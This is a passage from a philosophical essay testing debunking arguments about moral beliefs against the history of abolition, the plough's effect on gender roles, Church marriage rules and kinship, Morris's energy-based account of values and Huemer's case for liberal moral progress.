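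His main example is a stranger starving on the other side of the world. Most of us know that such people exist and don't think of ourselves as killing them. Haskell listed four conditions that have to hold before we feel obliged to help:

1. We accept a moral rule that tells us to help strangers.
2. We see ourselves as causally involved in the stranger's suffering.
3. We can see a series of steps from something we do to the end of that suffering.
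4. Those steps are familiar enough that failing to take them would seem like a departure from our normal behaviour.

If someone invented a cheap way of reaching any starving person within minutes, people who had thought the day before that they were doing nothing wrong would start to feel like murderers, even though their moral rules had not changed. Haskell thought the growth of long-distance trade had a similar but smaller effect. A Londoner who routinely arranged for things to happen in Jamaica could no longer think of slavery there as a misfortune like bad weather.

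John Ashworth replied that wage labour, rather than market trade, was the feature of capitalism that turned people against slavery. Slaveholders were also deeply involved in markets. Sugar planters signed contracts with London merchants, worried about credit and planned several harvests ahead, so by Haskell's reasoning they should have been among the first to object to slavery. Ashworth argued that as more people sold their labour to strangers, they came to rely on the home and the individual conscience as protection against a society of pure self-interest. Slavery threatened both, because it broke up families and left the slave's conscience at the mercy of a master. The Dutch are also hard to explain on Haskell's account, since they were the great traders of the seventeenth century but had only a feeble anti-slavery movement and kept slavery in their colonies until 1863.

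Haskell could answer that he had described only preconditions. A planter may have a long causal reach and still have every reason not to think about its effects. That seems right, but then the market doesn't explain why some people used their new reach to help slaves and others used it to buy more of them. Davis at least tries to explain this selectivity. His theory explains the Sheffield petition less well, unless cutlers who expected to lose business had somehow absorbed the factory owners' outlook.

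### Wage labour as an alternative

Pleasants tries to explain why people who could see the suffering in front of them still did nothing, a question Haskell's list leaves open. For most of history nearly everyone regarded slavery as natural and inevitable, much as people regard ageing. Pleasants argues that they could see how cruel it was but couldn't imagine doing without it, and that they weren't ignorant of some moral fact about it. Aristotle wrote that masters would have no need of slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, by which he meant that masters would always need slaves.

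On this view, moral criticism of slavery began to have an effect when people could point to wage labour as a working alternative. In *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, Pleasants compares such changes to scientific revolutions, in which scientists replace a whole framework. They rarely abandon a theory with problems until they have another one.

Pleasants's appeal to wage labour as an alternative to slavery explains the timing of abolition better than the arguments against slavery do, since those arguments were old. But people had also worked for wages in ancient Rome and medieval Europe, so Pleasants must add that by the late eighteenth century wage labour had become common enough to look like a general replacement. Even then, it didn't look like one everywhere. Kaufmann and Pape report that the British public learned from the debates over sugar duties in the 1840s that free labour on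 sugar plantations was less efficient than slave labour.

Owners may also have called slavery necessary because they liked it. Adam Smith thought slave labour was usually the most expensive kind, since a person who can own nothing has no reason to work harder than he must. He therefore needed psychology as well as economics to explain why slavery persisted. *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets* (Garrett, 2025) reconstructs his explanation, which is that people enjoy dominating others and will pay for the pleasure if their crop is profitable enough. If so, the belief that slavery was indispensable was partly a rationalisation, and the arrival of wage labour would have removed an excuse rather than corrected an honest mistake.

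### Could it have gone the other way?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning that it could quite easily not have happened. He emphasises how much depended on a small number of Quakers. Many Quakers owned slaves in 1700. Activists such as Benjamin Lay, who once splattered a Quaker meeting with red juice to represent the blood of slaves, spent decades shaming them, and in 1776 the Quakers of Philadelphia forbade their members to own slaves. Quakers then helped to found the British campaign, and Britain pressed other countries to abolish slavery too. Industrialisation alone would not necessarily have ended slavery. The cotton mills of Lancashire ran on cotton picked by American slaves, and in the Second World War Nazi Germany forced millions of foreigners to work in a modern industrial economy.

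MacAskill relies on the historian Christopher Brown, who told 80,000 Hours that moral progress is far from inevitable. In his book *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown argued that the American Revolution gave Britons a new reason to care about slavery. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way to win back moral prestige. Without that quarrel, dislike of slavery might have remained a private sentiment. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says he is now somewhat less sceptical that new moral outlooks in the eighteenth century mattered. He says they deepened an existing bias against slavery.

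In 1791 the slaves of French Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began the largest slave revolt in history, and by 1794 they had forced France to abolish slavery in its colonies. Napoleon sent an army to reverse this and lost. The revolt is difficult to explain by the influence of Quakers, and slavery in the Caribbean would have been under threat even without Quaker abolitionists like Benjamin Lay. But revolts on that scale almost always failed, and Napoleon did restore slavery in Guadeloupe. Huemer would add that abolition belongs to a much broader liberal trend, which an accident among Quakers can't explain. It is reasonable to think that the date and manner of abolition were accidental, and to be unsure whether abolition itself was.

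The passage of abolition could also have been contingent even if the belief that slavery is wrong was not. If the Whigs hadn't needed Dissenting votes in 1832, British slaves might have been freed decades later, but most Britons would presumably still have thought slavery wrong. MacAskill's argument applies to the belief only if he is right about an earlier period, when almost nobody with influence held it.

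### Injustice as a cause

Enslaved people have played only a small part in these explanations. Some realists give them a central role and argue that slavery ended partly *because* it was unjust.

Railton (1986), a naturalist realist, describes in *Moral Realism* how this could work. He proposes that an arrangement is morally right to the extent that people would approve of it if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. An arrangement that ignores a group's interests therefore falls short of rightness, and it also tends to make that group frustrated and restless. If the group can organise, it pressures everyone else to take its interests into account, and the society's norms move closer to what is right.

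This can begin without anyone believing that the arrangement is unjust. Railton imagines a society that neglects some of its members, though all of them think it is just. Morale falls and authority weakens, and people conclude only later that something is unfair. He compares this to a roof that collapses under snow because its rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" helps explain the collapse because it refers to what a roof needs to bear that much snow, and a roof that lacks it will collapse whatever the builder thought.

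The theory predicts that morality will develop unevenly. Bans on theft and violence should come early, since almost anyone can steal or hit, and almost everyone benefits from the bans. Norms against slavery and caste should come later, because the people who suffer under these hierarchies have little power to hurt those who benefit. This fits the history fairly well, and gives realists a reply to critics who ask why a moral truth took so long to be accepted. But the theory is flexible enough to fit many different histories. Railton himself says that plantation slavery arose late and lasted for centuries, that under some conditions we should expect things to get worse, and that his account is sketchy and one-sided.

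Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, applies the idea to slavery in detail. As Blake (2012) summarises it in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, Cohen's argument is that slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity, and that these same facts made it hard to maintain. Slaves ran away, worked slowly and rebelled, which was costly for their owners, and other people opposed slavery on moral grounds because of the same facts. Andrés Luco defends a general version that he calls the naturalist-realist hypothesis, that objective moral facts, understood as natural facts, were among the causes of abolition and some other progressive changes.

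Events in Jamaica show how the two routes could combine. Around Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of slaves rebelled there. The colonists killed hundreds of them, blamed Baptist missionaries and wrecked their chapels. The missionary William Knibb returned to Britain and campaigned for emancipation among the Dissenters whose votes the Whigs needed. Kaufmann and Pape explain why Parliament listened to the Dissenters, but the rebellion was part of what Parliament heard about.

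The obvious objection is that the natural facts fully explain what happened. The slaves were hungry, beaten and separated from their children, they hated it, and they fought back. Saying that this was also unjust seems to add nothing to the explanation. Leiter (2001) argues that defenders of moral explanations need to show more than that moral facts are relevant to what happened. Realists want to infer that moral facts exist from the fact that the best explanation of our experience includes them, so they have to show that leaving them out makes the explanation worse. He thinks there is no reason to believe that it does.

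Naturalists can reply that anyone who cites the disregard of these interests as an explanation has already cited the injustice, just as anyone who cites H₂O has cited water. Cohen can also claim that the word "unjust" is informative, because it conveys that slavery conflicted with the slaves' fundamental interests and not with some passing wish.

But slaveholders had interests too, and they also resisted when those interests were threatened. In 1861 the American slave states began a war that killed more than 600,000 people. People resist when their interests are frustrated, whether the frustration is unjust or fair. If the outcome depends on who can fight or organise, Railton's mechanism favours the strong as readily as the wronged. He could answer that slaves far outnumbered owners and had far more at stake, so if power were equal, the pressure from each side would roughly match the moral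 weight of its interests. But slaves never have anywhere near as much power as their owners.

So Railton and Cohen show that if slavery is wrong because of what it does to slaves, then what made it wrong helped to bring it down. A slaveholder could accept their history and still deny that slavery is wrong for that reason. Blake has a different worry, that injustice can easily last. People are good at persuading themselves that an arrangement they benefit from is fair, and sometimes the victims agree. After slavery ended in the American South, many of its worst features returned under the segregation laws known as Jim Crow.

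Explaining why slavery ended is also different from explaining why people believe it was wrong. Sinclair, in *Moral Explanations*, treats "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise" as an explanation of an event and distinguishes it from explanations of moral beliefs, which are what debunkers are interested in. For beliefs, the naturalist's best case is the slave, whose conviction that slavery is wrong comes directly from suffering it. This does not help non-naturalist realists, who hold that moral facts cause nothing. Leffler, in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, extends Street's dilemma to them by asking how the contingent social and psychological causes of moral progress could be related to such facts.

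### How power distorts moral belief

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the history of slavery to argue that power makes people worse at moral reasoning. Powerful people can ignore complaints, and those who depend on them learn not to complain. A planter who asked his slaves whether they were content would have been told that they were, and could then cite their answers as evidence.

Anderson argues that slavery's defenders were largely unmoved by the methods that moral philosophers recommend. White abolitionists in the United States appealed to general principles and pointed out inconsistencies, but slaveholders had answers. If an abolitionist quoted the Golden Rule, they replied that it requires a master to treat his slaves as he would reasonably want to be treated if he were a slave, and that it no more requires him to free them than it requires a judge to release every prisoner who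 would like to go home. In Anderson's view, resistance did more to correct the bias of slavery's defenders than argument did. Slaves who rebelled, or who escaped and then spoke in public about their lives, made it harder to believe that slaves were content or incapable of freedom.

Buchanan and Powell point out that powerful people can gain by spreading false beliefs about threats. Planters had warned for years that freed slaves would massacre the whites, but no massacre followed emancipation in the British colonies in the 1830s. Their other prediction, that sugar production would suffer, was correct.

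Critics may say that Anderson's account relies too much on resistance by the victims. Animals and small children have never organised a revolt, but many countries have laws against cruelty to both. Railton makes a similar concession about children and future generations, whose interests he thinks other people have to adopt as their own. Argument was also more persuasive to people who had less to lose. Most Britons who signed petitions against the slave trade had never owned a slave, and many had read or heard accounts by former slaves.

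### Whose belief loses its support?

The slaveholder's belief that slavery was acceptable is easy to debunk. He would have held it whether or not it was true, since he lived on the proceeds of slavery, and he had made sure that he rarely heard from the people best placed to correct him. We can see this problem without assuming that slavery is wrong, just as we would see it in a man who judged a boundary dispute in his own favour after locking up his neighbour's witnesses. The slaveholder's conviction therefore doesn't count as evidence that slavery was acceptable, and neither does the testimony of the many respectable people who repeated it.

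Even if Eric Williams or Davis was right, the abolitionist's belief would not necessarily be undermined equally, because an interest in ending slavery is not automatically an interest in condemning it. If Williams was right about profits, they explain why Parliament voted as it did, but the belief that slavery is wrong was already common by then among people who had no stake in the price of sugar. We could, however, no longer cite the votes as evidence that moral conviction can move a government.

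Davis's theory does apply to people's beliefs, but it most threatens the belief that wage labour was acceptable because it wasn't slavery. A factory owner had an obvious motive for believing this, since he needed to think well of employing people for wages. His belief that slavery was wrong could still have been true. To undermine that belief as well, Davis would have to show that the owner would have condemned slavery even if the slaves had been well treated and free to leave. Nobody has shown that, and it isn't very plausible.

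Haskell argues that people already believed they should help strangers, and that the market changed what they noticed and felt able to affect. Pleasants argues that people learned they could do without slavery. In both accounts, people applied an old moral belief to new circumstances, so neither account gives us a reason to drop the belief. But neither explains why people held it, and we can't learn from the history of the sugar trade whether the process that produced it tracked the truth.

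Few people today hold their view of slavery because of what happened to Quaker manufacturers or Whig majorities, and many have read what former slaves wrote. Slave traders kidnapped Ottobah Cugoano as a boy in what is now Ghana. He published an attack on slavery in London in 1787, and readers can still assess his arguments without knowing who profited from abolition.

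## Women's roles, kinship and obedience: technology and institutions as the explanation

Around 2000, interviewers for the World Values Survey asked people in 62 countries whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. In Iceland 3.6 per cent agreed, and in Egypt 99.6 per cent. Economists can compare beliefs about women's work across dozens of countries and hundreds of ethnic groups, while historians of abolition have to work from the petitions, votes and trade figures of a few countries. The economists have therefore been able to measure causes that the historians can only argue about, and the plough seems to be one cause of beliefs about women's work.

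In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup traced differences in women's roles to whether a society traditionally farmed with hoes or ploughs. Where people farm with hoes and digging sticks, women do much of the work. Ploughing takes a strong grip and upper body, either to pull the plough or to control the animal that pulls it. Ploughed fields also need less weeding, which was usually a job for women and children, and it is easier to look after a toddler while hoeing than while driving oxen. So in plough societies men tended to work in the fields and women at home, and people came to believe that women belonged at home. Boserup thought this belief could survive long after most people had stopped farming.

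### Measuring the effect of the plough

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this with the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups as they were before industrialisation. Of the 1,156 groups with data on plough use, 159 used the plough. Among the farming societies, women did a much smaller share of the farm work in those that used the plough. The difference was 0.88 points on a five-point scale from "males only" to "females only".

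To link these groups to people alive today, they matched each of 7,612 modern languages to a group in the Atlas and used population maps to estimate what share of each country's people had ancestors who ploughed. The table shows the estimated differences between a country where everyone's ancestors ploughed and one where nobody's did, after adjusting for present income and historical conditions such as climate and settlement.

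| | Average across countries | Difference if all ancestors ploughed | Share of variation that ploughs account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force | 51% | 12 points lower | 6% |
| Firms with a woman among the main owners | 35% | 15 points lower | 11% |
| Seats in parliament held by women | 12% | 5 points lower | 3% |

These differences are large compared with the averages, but the last column shows that most of the variation between countries has other causes. Ploughs can't explain differences within western Europe, because nearly everyone's ancestors there used them. The comparison group includes hunters and herders as well as hoe farmers, but allowing for this changes the result only slightly.

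Countries differ in many ways, so Alesina and colleagues also compared people within the same country. People in districts with more plough ancestry were more likely to say that men should come first for jobs and that men make better political leaders, although the first result was only marginally significant. The difference in women's employment disappeared in this comparison, but it reappeared in census data on 4.5 million women in eight countries, which recorded each woman's ethnic group. Women from groups that had used the plough were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district. There was no clear effect in Mongolia, where even the groups with ploughs lived mainly off their animals, or in the Philippines. Alesina and colleagues have no explanation for the Philippine result.

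### Did the plough come first?

Societies that already thought women belonged at home may have been quicker to take up the plough. To deal with this possibility, Alesina and colleagues used an *instrument*, a variable that affects the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it. A plough is very useful for growing wheat, barley and rye, which require farmers to prepare a lot of land in a short time, but much less useful for sorghum and millet. Soil and climate determine which of these crops will grow, and attitudes to women affect neither. People whose ancestors lived on land suited to wheat, barley and rye are more likely to have ancestors who ploughed, and they have less equal gender roles today. With this method, the estimated effect on women's participation in the labour force rises from 12 percentage points to 22.

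However, this estimate uses two instruments, suitability for the wheat group and suitability for the sorghum group, which should give roughly the same answer if both affect women's work only through the plough. A standard check, the Hansen test, finds no conflict between them for firm ownership or seats in parliament, but a clear one for the labour force. The conflict arises because, in the study's own figures, ancestral land suited to sorghum and millet goes with much higher female employment today but not with less ploughing, so such land must also affect women's work in another way. The main estimates hold after controlling for slope, soil depth, temperature and rainfall, but these controls don't explain what that other way is. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) uses the plough study as one of its worked examples.

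The basic correlation has held up well. *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles* (Baiardi and Naghi, 2024) reanalysed the data with machine-learning methods that allow for more complicated relationships between the variables, and found an even larger effect on women's employment. *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality* (Vu, 2025) found that plough ancestry predicts women's labour force participation in every year from 1991 to 2022 but doesn't predict men's, as we would expect if the plough affected gender roles and not employment in general.

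Neighbouring countries resemble each other in many ways, so they are not fully independent pieces of evidence. The economist Morgan Kelly showed in 2019 that randomly generated maps can often "predict" modern outcomes about as well as the historical causes researchers have proposed. The plough result holds after Vu corrects for the resemblance between neighbours. But societies that have farmed for longer also tend to have less equal gender roles, even after accounting for plough use, so the plough may be one part of a larger change that came with intensive farming.

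### Beliefs that people take with them

The plough might have led to laws and labour markets that keep women at home without affecting what anyone believes. This possibility matters for a debunking argument because its causal premise is about beliefs. To separate the effect on beliefs from the effect on institutions, Alesina and colleagues looked at the children of immigrants, who grew up under the same laws as their neighbours but learned some of their values from parents born elsewhere.

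In the United States, daughters of immigrants from countries with a plough tradition were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than daughters of other immigrants. In Europe, children of immigrants from plough countries were 7 to 9 points more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job than women. Both effects are a third to a half as large as the corresponding effects in comparisons across countries. This suggests that a good part of the plough's influence works through values that parents pass on, and the rest through institutions or other features of the countries.

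This is the least secure part of the evidence. The European effect falls by about half without an adjustment for income in the parents' country. Vu also finds that the immigrant estimates become much less precise in a model that lets traditions persist more strongly in some societies than in others. The idea behind this model is that people whose ancestors lived through an unstable climate should be less attached to tradition, because copying one's grandparents makes more sense if one's life resembles theirs. With a broader set of immigrants, Vu finds some evidence that ancestral ploughing matters less for such people.

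In countries where more people descend from plough-using societies, folk tales more often show men as violent and active and women as dependent and domestic. When Vu compares countries with similar tales, much of the link between ancestral plough use and women's employment disappears. But the tales could reflect how people lived rather than influence it.

### Cousins, clans and the Church

The family is another institution that might shape moral beliefs. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, argue that the medieval Church changed how Europeans think by restricting whom they could marry. From about AD 500, the Western Church (later the Roman Catholic Church) forbade marriage to a widening circle of relatives. The ban reached sixth cousins early in the second millennium, and also covered in-laws, step-relatives and godparents.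 The Church also opposed polygamy, adoption and arranged marriage, and often required newly married couples to set up their own household. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small families with weak ties to more distant relatives.

People who live in a clan depend on relatives for nearly everything and do well by obeying elders, fitting in and taking the clan's side, while people without one have to find partners, employers and friends among strangers. Schulz and colleagues therefore expected people to be more individualistic, less obedient and more trusting of strangers where the Church had been present for longer or kinship was weaker. They measured exposure to the Church as the number of centuries it had been present before 1500, adjusted for later migration. Their index of kinship intensity combines cousin marriage, polygamy, living with extended family, clans, and marriage within the community.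 They compared both with 24 measures of psychology and behaviour. Some are close to moral beliefs, such as whether children should learn obedience, and whether it is acceptable to lie in court for a friend whose reckless driving killed someone. Others measure conduct, such as how many parking tickets a country's diplomats in New York left unpaid while they had immunity.

Across countries, exposure to the Western Church had a correlation of 0.63 with an overall index of individualism and impartiality (1 would be a perfect correlation). Five more centuries under the Church were associated with a difference of roughly one standard deviation in several of the measures, including trust in outsiders relative to family and friends. On a bell curve, a score one standard deviation above the average is higher than about 84 per cent of scores. Exposure to the Eastern Church, which never banned cousin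 marriage so broadly, had no such relationship, although few countries were exposed to it.

The effects are much smaller within Europe. When Schulz and colleagues compared regions of the same country, five more centuries under the Church made a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in individualism, conformity, trust and belief in other people's fairness. Among children of immigrants in Europe, a thousand more years of Church exposure in the mother's home country made a difference of 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations. Comparisons within one country remove many rival explanations, so these figures are probably a better guide to the Church's influence on beliefs, though they leave out any influence it had on whole nations.

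Obedience fits the theory less well than trust does. In cross-country comparisons that adjusted for geography, Church exposure did not predict the belief that children should learn obedience. Stronger kinship predicted that belief only weakly. The share of people holding it was 3 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity.

Schulz and colleagues accept that without a decisive natural experiment they can't firmly establish that the Church caused any of this. Besides marriage rules, the Church brought monasteries and, later, universities. They adjust for these, but they can't adjust for every possible influence. In one of their checks, kinship intensity was still related to conformity, trust and individualism in much the same way among immigrants' children whose families came from countries with little or no exposure to the Western Church. This supports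 the claim that kinship shapes people's outlook, but not the claim that the Church changed European kinship.

Historians have reason to doubt the second claim. Schulz told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that good evidence shows Europe's kinship structure was once much like the rest of the world's. But in 1984 the historians Brent Shaw and Richard Saller argued that marriage between close relatives was already uncommon in the western Roman Empire before Christianity could have discouraged it. The Church found its widest bans unworkable, and in 1215 it narrowed them to third cousins and closer relatives. The Church may have reinforced a difference that already partly existed.

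Even if only the kinship half of the theory is right, it is a problem for selective debunkers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer wanted to discredit partiality by its evolutionary origin and to credit impartial concern to reason. Refusing to lie for a friend is far short of universal benevolence, but it is a step in that direction. The theory explains that step by marriage and household size alone, and nobody banned cousin marriage to make people fairer to strangers.

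### How practices spread without being right

Neither study assumes that anyone planned the results. Alesina and colleagues rely on a theory of cultural evolution that the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson set out in 1985. People can't work out the best choice every time, so they use rules of thumb learned from others. A rule spreads if those who follow it have more surviving children to teach, or if other people copy them because they seem successful. It can also spread because groups that follow it grow faster or conquer their neighbours.

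Small advantages are enough. Suppose that 10 per cent of households in a farming society think women should stay at home, and that in each generation such households gain 5 per cent more followers than the rest, whether children or imitators. These figures are invented. The ratio of believers to non-believers then grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation, so after *t* generations it is

(0.10 / 0.90) × 1.05^*t*.

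After 50 generations, 56 per cent of households hold the belief, and after 100 generations, 94 per cent do. We can calculate this without knowing whether the belief is fair to women, because even a monstrous belief with the same advantage would spread just as quickly.

A practice can also spread without benefiting everyone. If a household produces more grain when the wife stays indoors, its neighbours may copy it even if she is miserable. They may also copy habits that had nothing to do with the grain. A family that imitates a rich neighbour's ploughing could also adopt his opinions about wives, because it can't tell which made him rich.

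Cultural selection responds to some morally relevant facts. A rule against cheating spreads partly because cheating harms people, and those harms are presumably part of what makes cheating wrong. But selection responds to harm only when the harm affects who has children, who gets copied or which group wins. Widespread fraud can ruin a town's trade, but a wife may be unhappy without her household doing any worse. We should therefore expect selection to be least responsive to morally relevant facts when the people who suffer from a practice have the least influence on whether others copy it.

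### A set of values for each source of energy

The historian Ian Morris explains much of the history of values in this way in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that how a society gets its energy determines how large and complex it can be, and that this in turn favours some values over others. In his view, humans everywhere have evolved to care about things like fairness and loyalty, but they interpret these concerns differently depending on how they get their energy.

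In Morris's account, foragers disliked political and economic inequality, tolerated some inequality between men and women, and were fairly ready to use violence. Farmers approved of all three kinds of inequality. Their societies needed people to take orders, and kings who wanted to collect taxes had a reason to stop their subjects fighting each other. People who live on fossil fuels reject political inequality and inequality between men and women, are ambivalent about inequality of wealth, and disapprove of violence more strongly than anyone before them.

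Morris's explanation of farmers' views on women includes Boserup's division of labour but adds children and land. Many farmers' children died young, so women had to have a lot of them to be sure that some would survive, and spent much of their adult lives pregnant or nursing. Men with land to leave also wanted to be certain that their heirs were their own children, which gave them a motive to control their wives. Machines later made strength less important, and as more children survived, women had fewer of them. Morris begins the book with an old man he met on a dig in Greece in 1982, who was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, he answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris thinks the couple were living by values that had suited farmers for thousands of years, and were not being cruel or stupid.

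In the plough study, beliefs about women still differ according to how people's ancestors farmed, even between countries with similar incomes and among the children of immigrants in the same European country. Morris's three-stage scheme doesn't account for this. He could reply that values take time to adjust to a new source of energy. That is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because any society whose values don't match its energy source can be described as not having adjusted yet.

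### Can people believe this about their own values?

In a reply in the same volume, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes *positive values*, the values people actually hold, from *real moral values*, the ones they ought to hold. Morris writes about positive values. Korsgaard argues that nobody can hold a positive value without taking it to be a real one. Someone who values obedience in a wife thinks that wives *should* obey, rather than merely expecting obedience out of habit.

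This is a problem for the theory that values exist because they support a way of getting energy. Values can do this only if people act on them even when it is inconvenient, and people do that because they think the values are correct. If a farmer's wife became convinced that the duty to obey was only a device for running farms, she would have a reason to obey only when she cared about running the farm. The values Morris describes could therefore support a way of getting energy only among people who didn't believe his account was the whole truth about them.

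This doesn't prove that Morris is wrong, because a theory can be true even if believing it would change how people behave. Some useful rules also last without people thinking they have a deeper justification. Drivers keep to the left knowing that it is only a convention, but doing so is no burden to a driver as long as everyone else does it too. Obedience was a heavy burden on farmers' wives, and a convention that burdens some people much more than others is hard to keep up once everyone sees it as only a convention.

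Korsgaard suggests instead that humans may have some tendency to value what really is valuable, but that power and ideology can distort it. On this reading, the egalitarian values that foragers and modern people share are closer to the truth, and the values of farming societies, where a few people had so much to gain from everyone else's obedience, were distorted.

Morris answers that he sees no use for the idea of real moral values apart from the values people hold. In his view, nobody can step outside every way of life to check which values are correct, and the values that work best depend on how people get their energy. He also finds it hard to believe that farmers all over the world were fooled by ideology for thousands of years, because he thinks people have enough common sense to notice what works for them.

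The point about common sense is reasonable, but a woman might see that obedience is her best option and still think it unjust that she has no better one. Morris's answer also doesn't really address Korsgaard's argument. Suppose a reader in a fossil-fuel society believes that women and men should be equal, and then accepts Morris's theory. She can still say that equality suits an industrial economy. But she used to think that the old man in Greece should have let his wife ride, which is different from believing that equality suits her economy better than his. Either she gives up her belief about the old man, or she thinks it is better justified than Morris's theory allows.

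### What ploughs can tell us about who is right

The correlation with ploughs is good evidence for the causal premise as an explanation of why societies differ, but weaker evidence about any individual. Among the children of immigrants in Europe, about a third agreed that men should have more right to a job than women. If a plough heritage raises agreement by the estimated 7 to 9 percentage points, and never makes anyone less likely to agree, then about a quarter of those with such a heritage who agree would not have agreed without it. The other three-quarters would have held the belief anyway, so the plough doesn't explain their belief, though their reasons for it may be no better.

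Ancestral farming methods also don't explain why beliefs about women have changed so quickly. The share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 per cent in 1950 to 46 per cent in 1970, though their ancestors' farming methods were the same throughout. Nor does farming history always have the effect that Boserup's theory implies. Alesina and colleagues mention that women in the north-eastern United States went into the early factories in large numbers partly because they were less productive on farms.

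For the people whose belief does come from the plough, the epistemic premise looks strong. Wheat grows where the soil and weather suit it, which has no obvious connection with who deserves a job. But if people whose ancestors used hoes believe in equal access to work because sorghum grew well where they lived, their belief has an equally irrelevant cause. The discovery gives both groups a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't show which of them is right, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Alesina and colleagues say that Boserup's hypothesis is not about whether women were better off under one kind of farming than the other. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) quotes Jonathan Beauchamp, a co-author of the kinship study, as denying that weaker family ties are better, since close families also provide a safety net.

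We have to choose between the two beliefs by looking at the reasons people can give for them now. A farmer with a heavy plough had a sensible reason for leaving the ploughing to men, who were often better at it. His descendant in an office can't give that reason. He might say instead that men have families to support, but so do many women, and this would at most favour people with dependants. Someone whose ancestors used hoes can say that women need an income and independence as much as men do, and that reason is just as good for people whose ancestors used ploughs.

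## The worldwide spread of liberal values: discovery or social causes

The use of ploughs may explain why some societies keep women at home, and the price of sugar may explain some votes against the slave trade, but neither factor explains both. Huemer (2016) argued in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that debunking explanations in general have this weakness. Across most of the world, opinion on one issue after another has moved towards what he calls liberal values. He thinks the best explanation is that these values are correct and that people have gradually discovered this.

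Huemer defines liberal values as the moral equality of persons, respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Conservatives and socialists can both hold them, and he says that nearly every ethicist now does. He also thinks they belong together, unlike the tenets of "schliberalism", a creed he invented in which fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and promises don't bind. This matters because he wants to explain a single trend, not several separate ones.

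### The trends

Huemer's evidence covers war, murder, torture, execution, slavery, racial segregation, women's suffrage, democracy and colonial rule. Among his examples are these:

- Europe's homicide rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In societies without states, he reports, people kill one another so often that violence accounts for an estimated 10 to 30 per cent of all deaths.
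- Medieval governments executed people for stealing cabbages or gathering sticks on the Sabbath, and tortured suspects until they confessed. Over the past four hundred years Europe and most other countries have abolished torture.
- Slavery was widely accepted two centuries ago and is now illegal in every country.
- Most countries let women vote only after about 1920.
- In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards. When Huemer was writing, about half were, and democracy had reached about as many countries in the previous twenty years as in the two centuries before.

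These are mostly changes in what governments and individuals do, but Huemer argues that beliefs changed too. People once admired Alexander the Great for conquering his neighbours. In 1804 the American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over insulting remarks, which is hard to imagine now. Huemer thinks that Britain gave up India partly because the British had a conscience, unlike earlier conquerors such as Genghis Khan, who would have executed Gandhi.

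Democracy is the easiest of these trends to check against newer figures. Huemer counted a country as a democracy if it scored at least 6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, and he wrote that democracy seemed "poised to take over the globe". By number of countries, little has changed since. The V-Dem Institute, which rates governments on its own scale, counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies in its latest report, according to WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026).

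Measured by population, the evidence is much worse for Huemer. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that about 74 per cent of people now live under autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005, and that the share living in countries that are becoming more autocratic rose from 9 to 41 per cent over the same period. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that political rights and civil liberties worsened in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35. The decline has also reached established democracies, as V-Dem has just added Italy and the United Kingdom to its list of countries moving towards autocracy.

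The population figures depend heavily on India, which has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people and which V-Dem stopped counting as a democracy some years ago. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) concludes that all the leading measures show a recent decline in democracy, but that the decline is limited and many more people have democratic rights than in the past.

Two decades of democratic decline don't refute a theory about centuries, but Huemer can't dismiss them as too short a period to matter, because his own evidence includes a burst of democratization that lasted about twenty years. He could say that a government can become more autocratic without its citizens changing their minds, since a military coup mainly reflects what some soldiers wanted. That is true, but the same reasoning weakens his own evidence. Many countries became democracies when the Soviet Union collapsed,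 and this didn't require their citizens to have recently discovered anything about morality.

### Why natural selection can't explain the change

Some debunkers hold that our moral beliefs are adaptations, meaning that people have them because they helped our ancestors to reproduce. Huemer argues that such debunkers have to choose between three accounts of liberal values, and that none of them does what they need:

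- *Liberal values have always been adaptive.* Then they should have been common long ago. Humans existed for some 200,000 years before recorded history, and it would be strange if selection had produced these values only in the last few thousand.
- *They have never been adaptive.* Selection may then explain why most people used to hold illiberal values, but not why so many people now hold liberal ones. A liberal realist can welcome this answer, because it casts doubt only on values that liberals reject.
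- *They are adaptive now but didn't use to be.* The change has been far too quick for this. American segregation laws lasted until the 1960s, and nobody thinks that opinion then changed because racists were having fewer children.

A debunker could reply that the same genes can have different effects in different conditions, as in Buchanan and Powell's theory that people become more inclusive when they are safe and prosperous. Huemer objects that aristocrats were the safest and richest people of their time and did most of the oppressing. He adds that nearly everyone who ever lived was poor, so selection could not have prepared us for life in a rich society.

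Neither objection is decisive. A medieval duke was rich, but plague or a rival's army could still kill him. And because foragers had both good and bad years, selection could have favoured people who were friendlier to outsiders in the good ones, even though foragers never experienced conditions like those in modern Denmark. Huemer's trilemma does succeed, however, against anyone who explains liberal values by changes in our genes.

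### Coincidences and reformers

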